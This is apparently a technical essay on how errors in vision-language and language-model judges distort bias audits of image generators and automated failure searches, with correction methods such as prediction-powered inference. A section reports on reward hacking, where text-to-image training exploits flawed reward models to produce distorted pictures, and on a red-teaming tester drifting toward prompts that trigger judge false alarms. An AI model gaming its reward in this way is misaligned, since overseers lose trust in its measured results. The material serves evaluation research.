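Suppose that 100 pictures show 60 men and 40 women, and a judge labels 10% of the women as men but makes no other mistake. The count becomes 64 men and 36 women, which raises the ratio of men to women from 1.5 to 1.78. This increase is more than half as large as the change in gender ratio that Sagar and colleagues reported after fine-tuning Stable Diffusion. The same mislabelling also doubles the entropy score, from 0.03 to 0.06.

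This judge is right on 96 of the 100 pictures. Another judge with the same accuracy might label four of the men as women and report 56 to 44, a ratio of 1.27. If *p* is the true share of men, *a* the share of men labelled as women and *b* the share of women labelled as men, the measured share of men is

*p* (1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*) *b*.

The judge's labelling errors cancel out in the measured proportions only if it mislabels equal numbers of men and women. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) found that two real classifiers could have nearly the same average accuracy but produce different errors in the measured proportions, because those errors depend on the accuracy for each group.

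### When errors follow the occupation

Chinchure and colleagues estimated that MiniGPT-v2 answered 18% of questions wrongly. They simulated errors at that rate and found that the bias score changed by only 13%. But they assumed that errors were independent from picture to picture, so many would cancel out. If a judge guesses gender from a uniform or a workplace, its errors all skew the score in the same direction, and adding more pictures does not cancel them out.

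In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) provide evidence that VLMs guess in this way. They generated 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, and a person removed any that showed the worker's gender. Four VLMs then had to label each worker "male" or "female". All four labelled every firefighter male. Depending on the VLM, they labelled nurses male in 33% to 58% of pictures and hairdressers male in 88% to 97%, although 92% of US hairdressers are women.

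An image generator with no gender bias might draw 50 men and 50 women as firefighters, and the same as nurses. Suppose a mask or the camera angle hides the person's gender in 40 of each 100 pictures. If the judge labels the other 60 correctly and guesses "male" for the rest at the rates Qwen2-VL showed, 100% for firefighters and 33% for nurses, it would count 70 men among the firefighters and 43 among the nurses. The audit would then find a gender stereotype in the pictures that came entirely from the judge.

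A judge that labels people of unclear gender as men can also hide a stereotype. If a generator draws nearly all hairdressers as women, these labels will make the pictures look more balanced than they are.

Clothing may also matter. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed blue clothes to pink, the association with men inside the VLMs became much weaker. They measured the models' internal activity, not their answers, so the result does not give an error rate.

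The wording of the question makes a large difference, as three of the four VLMs almost never mentioned gender when asked for a description instead of a guess. The VLMs were also largely accurate when gender was visible. Such errors are therefore unlikely to explain the most extreme results, such as Kolli and colleagues' judge labelling 97% to 100% of carpenters male. They could explain a good part of a smaller difference, especially in jobs with helmets or masks.

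Kolli and colleagues acknowledge that their judge's associations with occupations may affect its labels, and their main accuracy test can't rule this out. They asked generators for "a photo of a male bartender" and similar pictures, and the judge found the requested attribute 90.2% of the time. But they had chosen the attributes already most common for each occupation, so a judge that guessed from the occupation would also do well. In a separate check on 1,200 pictures, the judge's labels matched people's 82.6% of the time across all attributes. A comparison limited to people who are untypical of their occupation, such as female carpenters, would be a better test.

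### Error rates for gender, age and race

Many audits check their judge against FairFace, which is both a dataset of labelled faces and a classifier trained on it. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tested this classifier on photographs with known labels.

| Labeller | Checked against | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, in *OpenBias* | FairFace classifier, generated pictures | 93% | 72% | 56% |
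| InternVL, in Luo and colleagues | people, 1,000 generated pictures | 100% | 82% | 74% |
| The same, after fine-tuning | people, 1,000 generated pictures | 100% | 95% | 99% |
| FairFace classifier | labelled photographs | 97% | 86% | 90% |

LLaVA's race labels are too unreliable to detect any but very large differences, even if some of its 44% disagreement with FairFace comes from FairFace's own mistakes. Fine-tuning helped InternVL a great deal. Its perfect score on gender is probably due to clear pictures, so it would be unwise to expect the same result for a firefighter in a mask.

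None of these averages gives the errors for each group, which are what distort a ratio. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) cites a 2018 audit of commercial gender classifiers that were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about more than 30% of darker-skinned women. Those classifiers are old, but accuracy can still differ between groups in newer models. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested VLMs on nearly 2,000 photographs, with equal numbers of men and women from seven racial groups. When the pictures showed little more than the face, some model families were more accurate for men and others for women. Replacing one judge with another could therefore turn an overcount of men into an overcount of women.

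Skin tone poses a further difficulty because lighting can shift its apparent shade in a picture by more than one step on the ten-step Monk scale. Balestrio therefore corrected the pictures for lighting and measured skin colour directly instead of asking a VLM. The audit covered 3,200 pictures from two commercial generators, made with prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". More than 96% of the people looked white. Google's generator produced mostly women, while OpenAI's produced mostly men.

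A judge's accuracy can also depend on which generator is being tested. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled bias correctly in 92.7% of cases for open image generators but only 69.5% for proprietary ones. The open generators probably produced more neutral images, which are easier to label. Using Gemini's labels to compare the two groups would have mixed its errors with real differences in bias, and the researchers used human labels for their main results.

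### Being made to choose

Generated people have no gender identity, so an audit can only record how they look. Luo and colleagues use two gender categories because they don't think a picture can reliably show that someone is non-binary. This is reasonable, but it means the audit can't show whether a generator omits or caricatures non-binary people. Luo and colleagues also have no Hispanic or Latino category, for a similar reason, so the judge has to place someone who looks Latino in one of the four remaining groups.

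In OpenBias, the two genders come from the doctor example in Llama's instructions. OpenBias takes its examples from Llama's earlier output to avoid adding human bias, but this can also pass on the model's tendencies.

An "unknown" option prevents some forced guesses, but auditors then have to decide how to count the "unknown" answers. If a judge labels 20 pictures male, 5 female and 75 unknown, OpenBias scores the result as 80% male, the same score as a generator that drew 80 clear men and 20 clear women. Luo and colleagues' pipeline queries the judge again after an "unknown" and discards the picture if the answer is still "unknown". Reporting the number of unclear pictures would let readers tell such results apart.

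Dai and colleagues kept "neither" in their results, which showed that this method can't measure some biases at all. For socioeconomic status, disability, sexual orientation and nationality, the judges answered "neither" for more than 70% of neutral pictures. Even when the prompts named the attributes, both the stereotype and its opposite were recognisable in at most 12% of cases. A low rate of stereotypes in these categories is therefore not evidence of fairness. If the judges had been given only two options, they would still have produced a rate, but it would not have revealed this problem.

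### Biases that the proposer leaves out

In OpenBias, Llama proposes biases from captions without access to the images, so it can only name biases it predicts from the text. A filter then removes rarely proposed biases. For example, the pipeline would test for a bias involving wheelchair users only if Llama had proposed it for at least 30 captions.

*MineTheGap* (2025) instead searches for prompts that lead to biased pictures. When its researchers gave 200 of these prompts to OpenBias, OpenBias identified only 19 different biases. For "A hedgehog nestled in a handwoven rattan basket", it considered the type of animal and the material of the basket, then discarded both because the prompt already specified them.

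*AutoDebias* (2025), which has a VLM look at the pictures before naming biases, reports 91.6% accuracy on pictures with known biases, compared with 31.1% for OpenBias. Its VLM had ten examples to learn from, so the comparison favours AutoDebias. Having the model look at the pictures is still a sensible remedy, and it fits the earlier finding that a language model named only two of CLIP's 14 weaknesses until it saw examples.

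Lists written by people have gaps as well. The stereotypes in IMPLICIT-Bench are in English and mostly come from the United States.

### What makes these audits worth doing

The main argument for automated audits is that models can label more pictures than people can. Kolli and colleagues had people check 1,200 of their 66,240 pictures, less than 2%. Dai and colleagues paid about $20 for GPT-5.4 to label all of their roughly 16,500 pictures, or about a tenth of a cent each. At this price, auditors can test many occupations and settings separately, which matters because opposite biases in different prompts can cancel out in an average.

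Human labels are not perfect either. *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) found that VLMs sometimes recognised a person's age group, gender or hair colour where human annotators had left it out. Dai and colleagues' judges also passed a fairly demanding check, in which twelve people rated how stereotypical the pictures for 100 scenes were without knowing the prompts. Ratings from Qwen3-VL and another VLM correlated with theirs at 0.76 and 0.78, higher than the 0.65 among the people themselves.

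Automated audits have also found biases that a list of genders, ages and races would miss. OpenBias found skews in laptop brands, train colours and types of bed. Most of these are harmless, but *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) found that objects can carry social stereotypes too. Its researchers generated 8,000 pictures with five models, mentioning different groups of people in the prompts. Laptops for women came out rose gold, and in 852 cases every picture had the same feature. An audit that only labels faces would have missed these biases.

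A search can also find familiar biases that remain in models adjusted to reduce them. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) tested versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had adjusted in this way. These versions gave balanced results on prompts written by people, but the search found ordinary, readable prompts for which up to 76% of the pictures showed men.

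## What judge errors do to a search for failures, and how to correct for them

Suppose a target fails 100 of 1,000 tests and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The judge catches 80 of the 100 real failures but also flags 90 of the 900 correct outputs. The tester gets a list of 170 reported failures, of which only 47% are real. Yet the judge is right on 89% of the outputs, which would look good in most agreement studies.

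The mix depends on how often the target really fails:

| Real failures in 1,000 tests | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of the list that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 300 | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |

As a target improves, false alarms make up a larger share of the list even if the judge stays the same. They also inflate the reported failure rate, from 10% to 17% in the first example. When failures are common, the reported rate is too low, because the judge misses more failures than it falsely reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the true failure rate at which the two kinds of error cancel out depends only on the judge's two error rates. For this judge, it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or one third.

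### When the search follows the false alarms

A closed loop can do worse than this, because a judge's error rates vary with the kind of output. Suppose the tester can write two kinds of prompt, A and B, and the judge catches 80% of real failures on both. Kind B might ask for crowded tables, where the judge often miscounts.

| | Kind A | Kind B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that really fail | 30% | 5% |
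| False-alarm rate on correct outputs | 5% | 40% |
| Real failures flagged, as a share of all outputs | 24% | 4% |
| False alarms, as a share of all outputs | 3.5% | 38% |
| All flagged outputs | 27.5% | 42% |

The search moves to B, where the target is one-sixth as likely to fail. If it starts with equal numbers of both kinds and ends with B alone, the reported failure rate rises from 35% to 42%, while the share of tests that reveal a real failure drops from 14% to 4%. Someone watching the reward would think training was going well. Under the formula given earlier for a policy with a KL penalty of 0.02, the difference in reward between the two kinds multiplies the odds in favour of B by about 1,400.

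Failures that the judge misses also affect where the search goes. If the target failed on a third kind of prompt as often as on A, but the judge caught only 10% of those failures, the judge would flag 6.5% of the outputs, and the search would move away from such prompts.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a general form of this problem, in which a program uses a predictive model to choose the best action. The model can have a very low average error on past data and still be badly wrong in a region that the data rarely covers. The program can then choose an action there because the model's errors make it look good.

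Chance adds to the effect even if the judge is perfect. Suppose the target fails 10% of the time on each of 64 prompts, and the tester draws 16 pictures for each. The prompt with the most failures will have about five on average, or 31%, although it is no harder than the others. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates the size of this effect for changes to an AI system. Suppose a change makes the system one point worse, and an unbiased measurement of the change has a standard error of one point. If developers accept the change only when it seems to help, the average measured gain in the cases they accept will be about half a point.

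New pictures for the selected prompt would bring the 31% back to about 10%. They would not help with kind B, because the judge would make the same mistakes on the new pictures.

### Rewards that let distorted pictures through

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies what happens when training optimises an imperfect score. Hong, Kao and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, a text-to-image model, for about 3,000 steps on each of several rewards. One reward, HPS, predicts which pictures people will like. Another uses the object detector Grounding DINO to check for the requested objects, and a third uses a fine-tuned VLM to judge whether the picture matches the prompt. They also trained the model on HPS and the detector together.

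Training on each reward raised that reward's score and often lowered other scores. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that scored lower on object checks. Training on the detector or the VLM produced simple scenes built around the requested objects, with lower scores for visual appeal. Every reward produced some distorted objects, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. The combined reward gave steadier results but did not prevent the distortions.

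To see why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one contained a distortion. They checked how often each reward scored the undistorted picture higher, counting a tie as half right. They tested more rewards than they had used for training.

| Reward | Undistorted picture higher | Tie | Distorted picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
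| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| New reward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Judges with similar accuracy can have different faults. Grounding DINO gave equal scores to 71% of the pairs, but it was right on 46 of the other 59. It usually misses distortion, presumably because a bent racket is still recognisable as a racket. HPS never gave equal scores, but its choices were little better than chance. MANIQA, a measure of image quality, scored the distorted picture higher in 60% of pairs, which is more than chance would explain. Training on such a score could encourage distortions.

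For the new reward, Hong and colleagues asked a small VLM whether a picture contained unrealistic artefacts, and used the probability of the answer "no" as the score. A program repeatedly rewrote the question to improve the VLM's answers on about 200 labelled pictures. The accuracy of 0.80 is encouraging for so little data, but it would be too high if any of those pictures were also among the 202 pairs.

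When the researchers added the new reward to HPS, the average score for realism on one benchmark rose from 0.45 to 0.58, and the score for visual appeal fell from 0.61 to 0.55. GPT-4o gave these scores, and it is unclear how well it detected the distortions. Its realism score for the smaller Janus-Pro rose from 0.36 before any training to 0.45 after training on HPS alone. For the larger version, the same training lowered the score from 0.55 to 0.47. Training may have made the small model's pictures more realistic in other ways, or GPT-4o may have missed the distortions. If people counted the distorted pictures before and after training, the counts would show how much more common they had become.

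In this experiment, Hong and colleagues trained the generator and rewarded pictures that scored well, so the generator benefited when a reward missed a fault. A search for failures leaves the target unchanged and rewards the tester for outputs judged to be bad, which means the tester benefits from false alarms. Reward hacking could be milder in such a search, because most testers can only choose words and must accept whatever the target produces, while the generator can change any part of a picture. The accuracies above therefore do not show how many false alarms to expect in a search for failures.

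### Correcting the failure rate

If the judge's error rates are known, a tester can work backwards from the reported failure rate to the true one. Let θ be the true failure rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. The judge flags a share *s* of the real failures and a share 1 − *c* of the correct outputs, so the flagged rate is

*p* = θ*s* + (1 − θ)(1 − *c*).

Collecting the terms with θ gives *p* = θ(*s* + *c* − 1) + (1 − *c*), and therefore

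θ = ( *p* + *c* − 1 ) / ( *s* + *c* − 1 ).

In the opening example, *p* is 0.17, and the formula gives (0.17 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.7, which is the correct 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges and estimate *s* and *c* from outputs that people have labelled. Their paper treats a correct answer as the "positive" result, so its sensitivity is *c* here and its specificity is *s*.

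The denominator, *s* + *c* − 1, is Youden's *J*, a measure of judge quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by *J* magnifies errors in the numerator. If a small error in the tester's estimate of the false-alarm rate shifts the numerator by 2 percentage points, the result shifts by about 3 points when *J* is 0.7 and by 10 points when *J* is 0.2.

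The correction gives the true failure rate, 10%, but does not identify which 80 of the 170 reported failures are real.

### What 75% agreement allows

An agreement rate alone is not enough for this correction, because it combines false alarms and misses. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL*, Gemini judged that the target failed 47.6% of the trained questioner's valid questions, and its verdicts on answers matched people's 75% of the time. If that agreement holds for these questions and people are right, a quarter of the verdicts are wrong, and the true failure rate depends on how many of those are false alarms and how many are misses.

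| Assumption about the errors | Sensitivity | Specificity | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are false alarms | 1.00 | 0.68 | 22.6% |
| Sensitivity and specificity are equal | 0.75 | 0.75 | 45.2% |
| All are misses | 0.66 | 1.00 | 72.6% |

The first and last rows are limits, not likely values, since most judges make both kinds of error. People checked 1,200 answers, so chance could move each limit by about 2.5 points.

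A judge that makes errors at the same rates on everyone's questions makes testers look more alike than they are. The untrained questioner had a reported failure rate of 32.2%. If the judge missed 25% of real failures and counted 25% of correct answers as failures, the true rate would be 14.4%. With the same error rates for both questioners, the gap between them would be 31 points, twice the reported gap.

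The gap could also come from the judge. Suppose the trained questioner's true failure rate was also 14.4%, but its longer questions raised Gemini's false-alarm rate from 25% to 43%. The failure rate measured by Gemini would again be 47.6%. But Gemini would agree with people on only about 60% of those questions, so measuring agreement separately for each questioner should reveal the problem. Jain and colleagues say their human study confirmed that the gains were real failures.

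### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. The judge scores all the outputs, people label a random sample, and the difference between their verdicts on the sample corrects the judge's overall rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it as

θ̂ = *p* − (1/*m*) Σ ( *ŷ*<sub>j</sub> − *y*<sub>j</sub> ),

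where *p* is the flagged rate on the unlabelled outputs and *m* the number that people labelled. For each labelled output, *ŷ*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the judge flagged it and *y*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if people found a failure.

Suppose people label 200 of 1,000 outputs and find 24 failures (12%), while the judge flags 40 of the same 200 (20%). The judge has overcounted by 8 percentage points. If it flags 17% of the other 800 outputs, the corrected estimate of the failure rate is 17 − 8 = 9%.

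This is 3 points lower than the 12% that people found. The judge flagged more outputs in the sample than elsewhere, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more failures than usual. But many of the judge's flags are false alarms, so a full 3 points is probably too much. An improved version, PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ:

θ̂ = *ȳ* + λ ( *p* − *p*<sub>sample</sub> ),

where *ȳ* is the failure rate that people found in the sample and *p*<sub>sample</sub> the judge's flagged rate there. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the simple version. For the judge in the opening example, the best weight is about 0.36, which gives 10.9%.

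The formulas in the same paper also show how precise each method would be for that judge, with a true failure rate of 10%:

| Method, with 200 of 1,000 outputs labelled | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Correction from sensitivity and specificity | ±7.2 points |
| Simple prediction-powered inference | ±5.2 points |
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±3.6 points |

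Two of the three methods that use the judge are less precise than ignoring it. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, simple prediction-powered inference is always more precise than correcting with the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues show that, in the most favourable case, when half of the outputs fail, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 0.85 on both for their correction to improve on human labels alone. With both at 0.9, the correction helps only for failure rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tried on comparisons of chatbot answers met the standard, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

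More verdicts from a weak judge add little precision. *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, added 5,000 verdicts from GPT-4o-mini to 200 human-labelled samples. The interval around one success rate narrowed only from 0.094 to 0.080. About 75 more human labels would have had the same effect, by the usual rule that the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. *The RAT* attributes the small gain to the judge's many false positives.

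### Recent guidance on reporting

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for what the judge's verdicts are worth in human labels:

*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *m* / ( 1 − ρ² (1 − *m*/*N*) ),

where *N* is the total number of outputs and ρ the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the example above, ρ² is 0.31, so 200 human labels work like 267. If Gemini's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.75 in the questioner experiment, ρ² would be about 0.25, and its verdicts could add at most a third to the value of the human labels. Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using the judge at all if it is below 0.2.

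The guidance also covers how to collect the labels:

- People should label a random sample, with at least 30 outputs for each condition that the study compares.
- Developers should tune the judge on different outputs. If they adjust its prompt after looking at the labelled sample, the sample will make the judge look better than it is.
- Researchers should apply the correction however high the agreement is.

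Arawjo supports the last point with simulations of two equally good systems. For scores on a rating scale, the risk of finding a false difference was greatest when agreement between the judge and people was between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that random errors can mask a judge's small bias toward one system, while the same bias in a consistent judge produces a statistically significant difference. With pass-or-fail verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but with a kappa of 0.81, tests in one setting still found a false difference about 37% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%.

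In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) recommends that researchers report sensitivity, specificity and *J* with confidence intervals, and state which sources of random variation each interval includes. Studies that compare models should report these figures for each model. If the figures are poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

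Together, the two papers ask for more than most of the studies described so far provide.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Using several judges would reduce errors if they made different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people.

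For each pair of judges, Kohli measured the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. With *k* judges and an average correlation φ, it is

*k* / ( 1 + (*k* − 1) φ ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Five judges already provide 1.96.

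The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but a tester would need human labels to know which judge was best. The panel was wrong in 9.1% of its unanimous verdicts.

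Choosing models from different companies helped little. The average correlation was 0.389 between models from different families and about 0.44 for the two same-family pairs of models. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Ambiguity in some sentence pairs could make judges disagree with the majority label together, but the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on the sentence pairs where people largely agreed.

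These were text tasks, so the figure may differ for pictures, though GPT-5.4 and Claude seemed to share errors on the office documents described earlier.

For a search, a panel could require two judges to flag an output before it counts as a failure. Take two judges like the one in the opening example:

| Rule | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Share of the list that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
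| One judge | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Both judges, independent errors | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Both judges, errors correlated at 0.4 | 70 | 41 | 63% |

The second judge still helps when its errors are correlated with the first judge's, but it leaves more than four times as many false alarms as an independent judge would. A search can then concentrate on the outputs that both judges get wrong.

Sending only the doubtful cases to a second model has the same limitation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, which choose from a fixed set of answers and give a confidence score but no explanation. On rating-scale criteria, the two kinds of judge agreed more with each other than with people. Sending a decision model's uncertain verdicts to a language model gained at most 2.7 points over the strongest single judge, because both were mostly wrong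 on the same items. Sending these cases to people, as Xu and colleagues did, avoids that problem but costs more.

### Calibration on outputs that a search has selected

The correction from sensitivity and specificity assumes that the judge has the same two rates on the labelled outputs as on the outputs under study. Prediction-powered inference assumes that people labelled a random sample of the outputs under study. A search can break both assumptions, because it changes which outputs the judge is given.

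In the earlier example with two kinds of prompt, suppose a researcher checks the judge before training, when 98% of the prompts are of kind A. The judge's measured specificity will be 94%, because kind B is too rare to affect it much. The search then moves to kind B, where specificity is 60%. The judge flags 42% of the outputs, and correcting with the figures from before training gives an estimated failure rate of 49%. The true rate is 5%, so the corrected estimate is worse than the uncorrected 42%.

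Fiedler found a similar reversal in real data, with no search involved. A judge graded the answers of two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions. Its *J* was 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. Gemma 3 was more accurate by 4.8 points, but the raw verdicts put it 11.5 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 21.8 points behind. Prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead at 13.7 points. Such a reversal could also happen when testers compare two vision systems, or one system before and after repair.

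*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence from adversarial tests of text models. In these tests, judges that had shown high agreement in earlier studies did little better than chance on outputs that another judge had already flagged, and false alarms inflated the reported success rates.

Even a check that uses the right outputs can measure the wrong kind of agreement. With GRPO, for example, the judge has to tell apart several attempts at the same photograph. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a judge of chatbot answers whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference labels overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. When it picked the best of four answers, it achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts,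 which don't help in choosing among answers to one prompt. The judge also gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs it had to separate. In a test with two answers per prompt, asking it to compare them directly raised its share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%.

The simplest remedy for a shifted sample is to stop training, have the finished tester generate new tests, and ask people to label a random sample of the results. The sample must include outputs that the judge passed, or it will not reveal the failures the judge missed. Prediction-powered inference then works as intended for that tester. If the researchers use the labels to improve the judge and resume training, they will need a new sample afterwards, because the tester may find other weaknesses in the judge. Fiedler explicitly excludes data that a program collects adaptively from the method's scope, so a correction from an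 early round of training should not replace a check at the end.

Checks during training can be much smaller. On prompts of kind B, fewer than one in ten flagged outputs is a real failure. A person who checked 20 of them would expect to find about two real failures, and could stop the search before it used the rest of its budget on these prompts.
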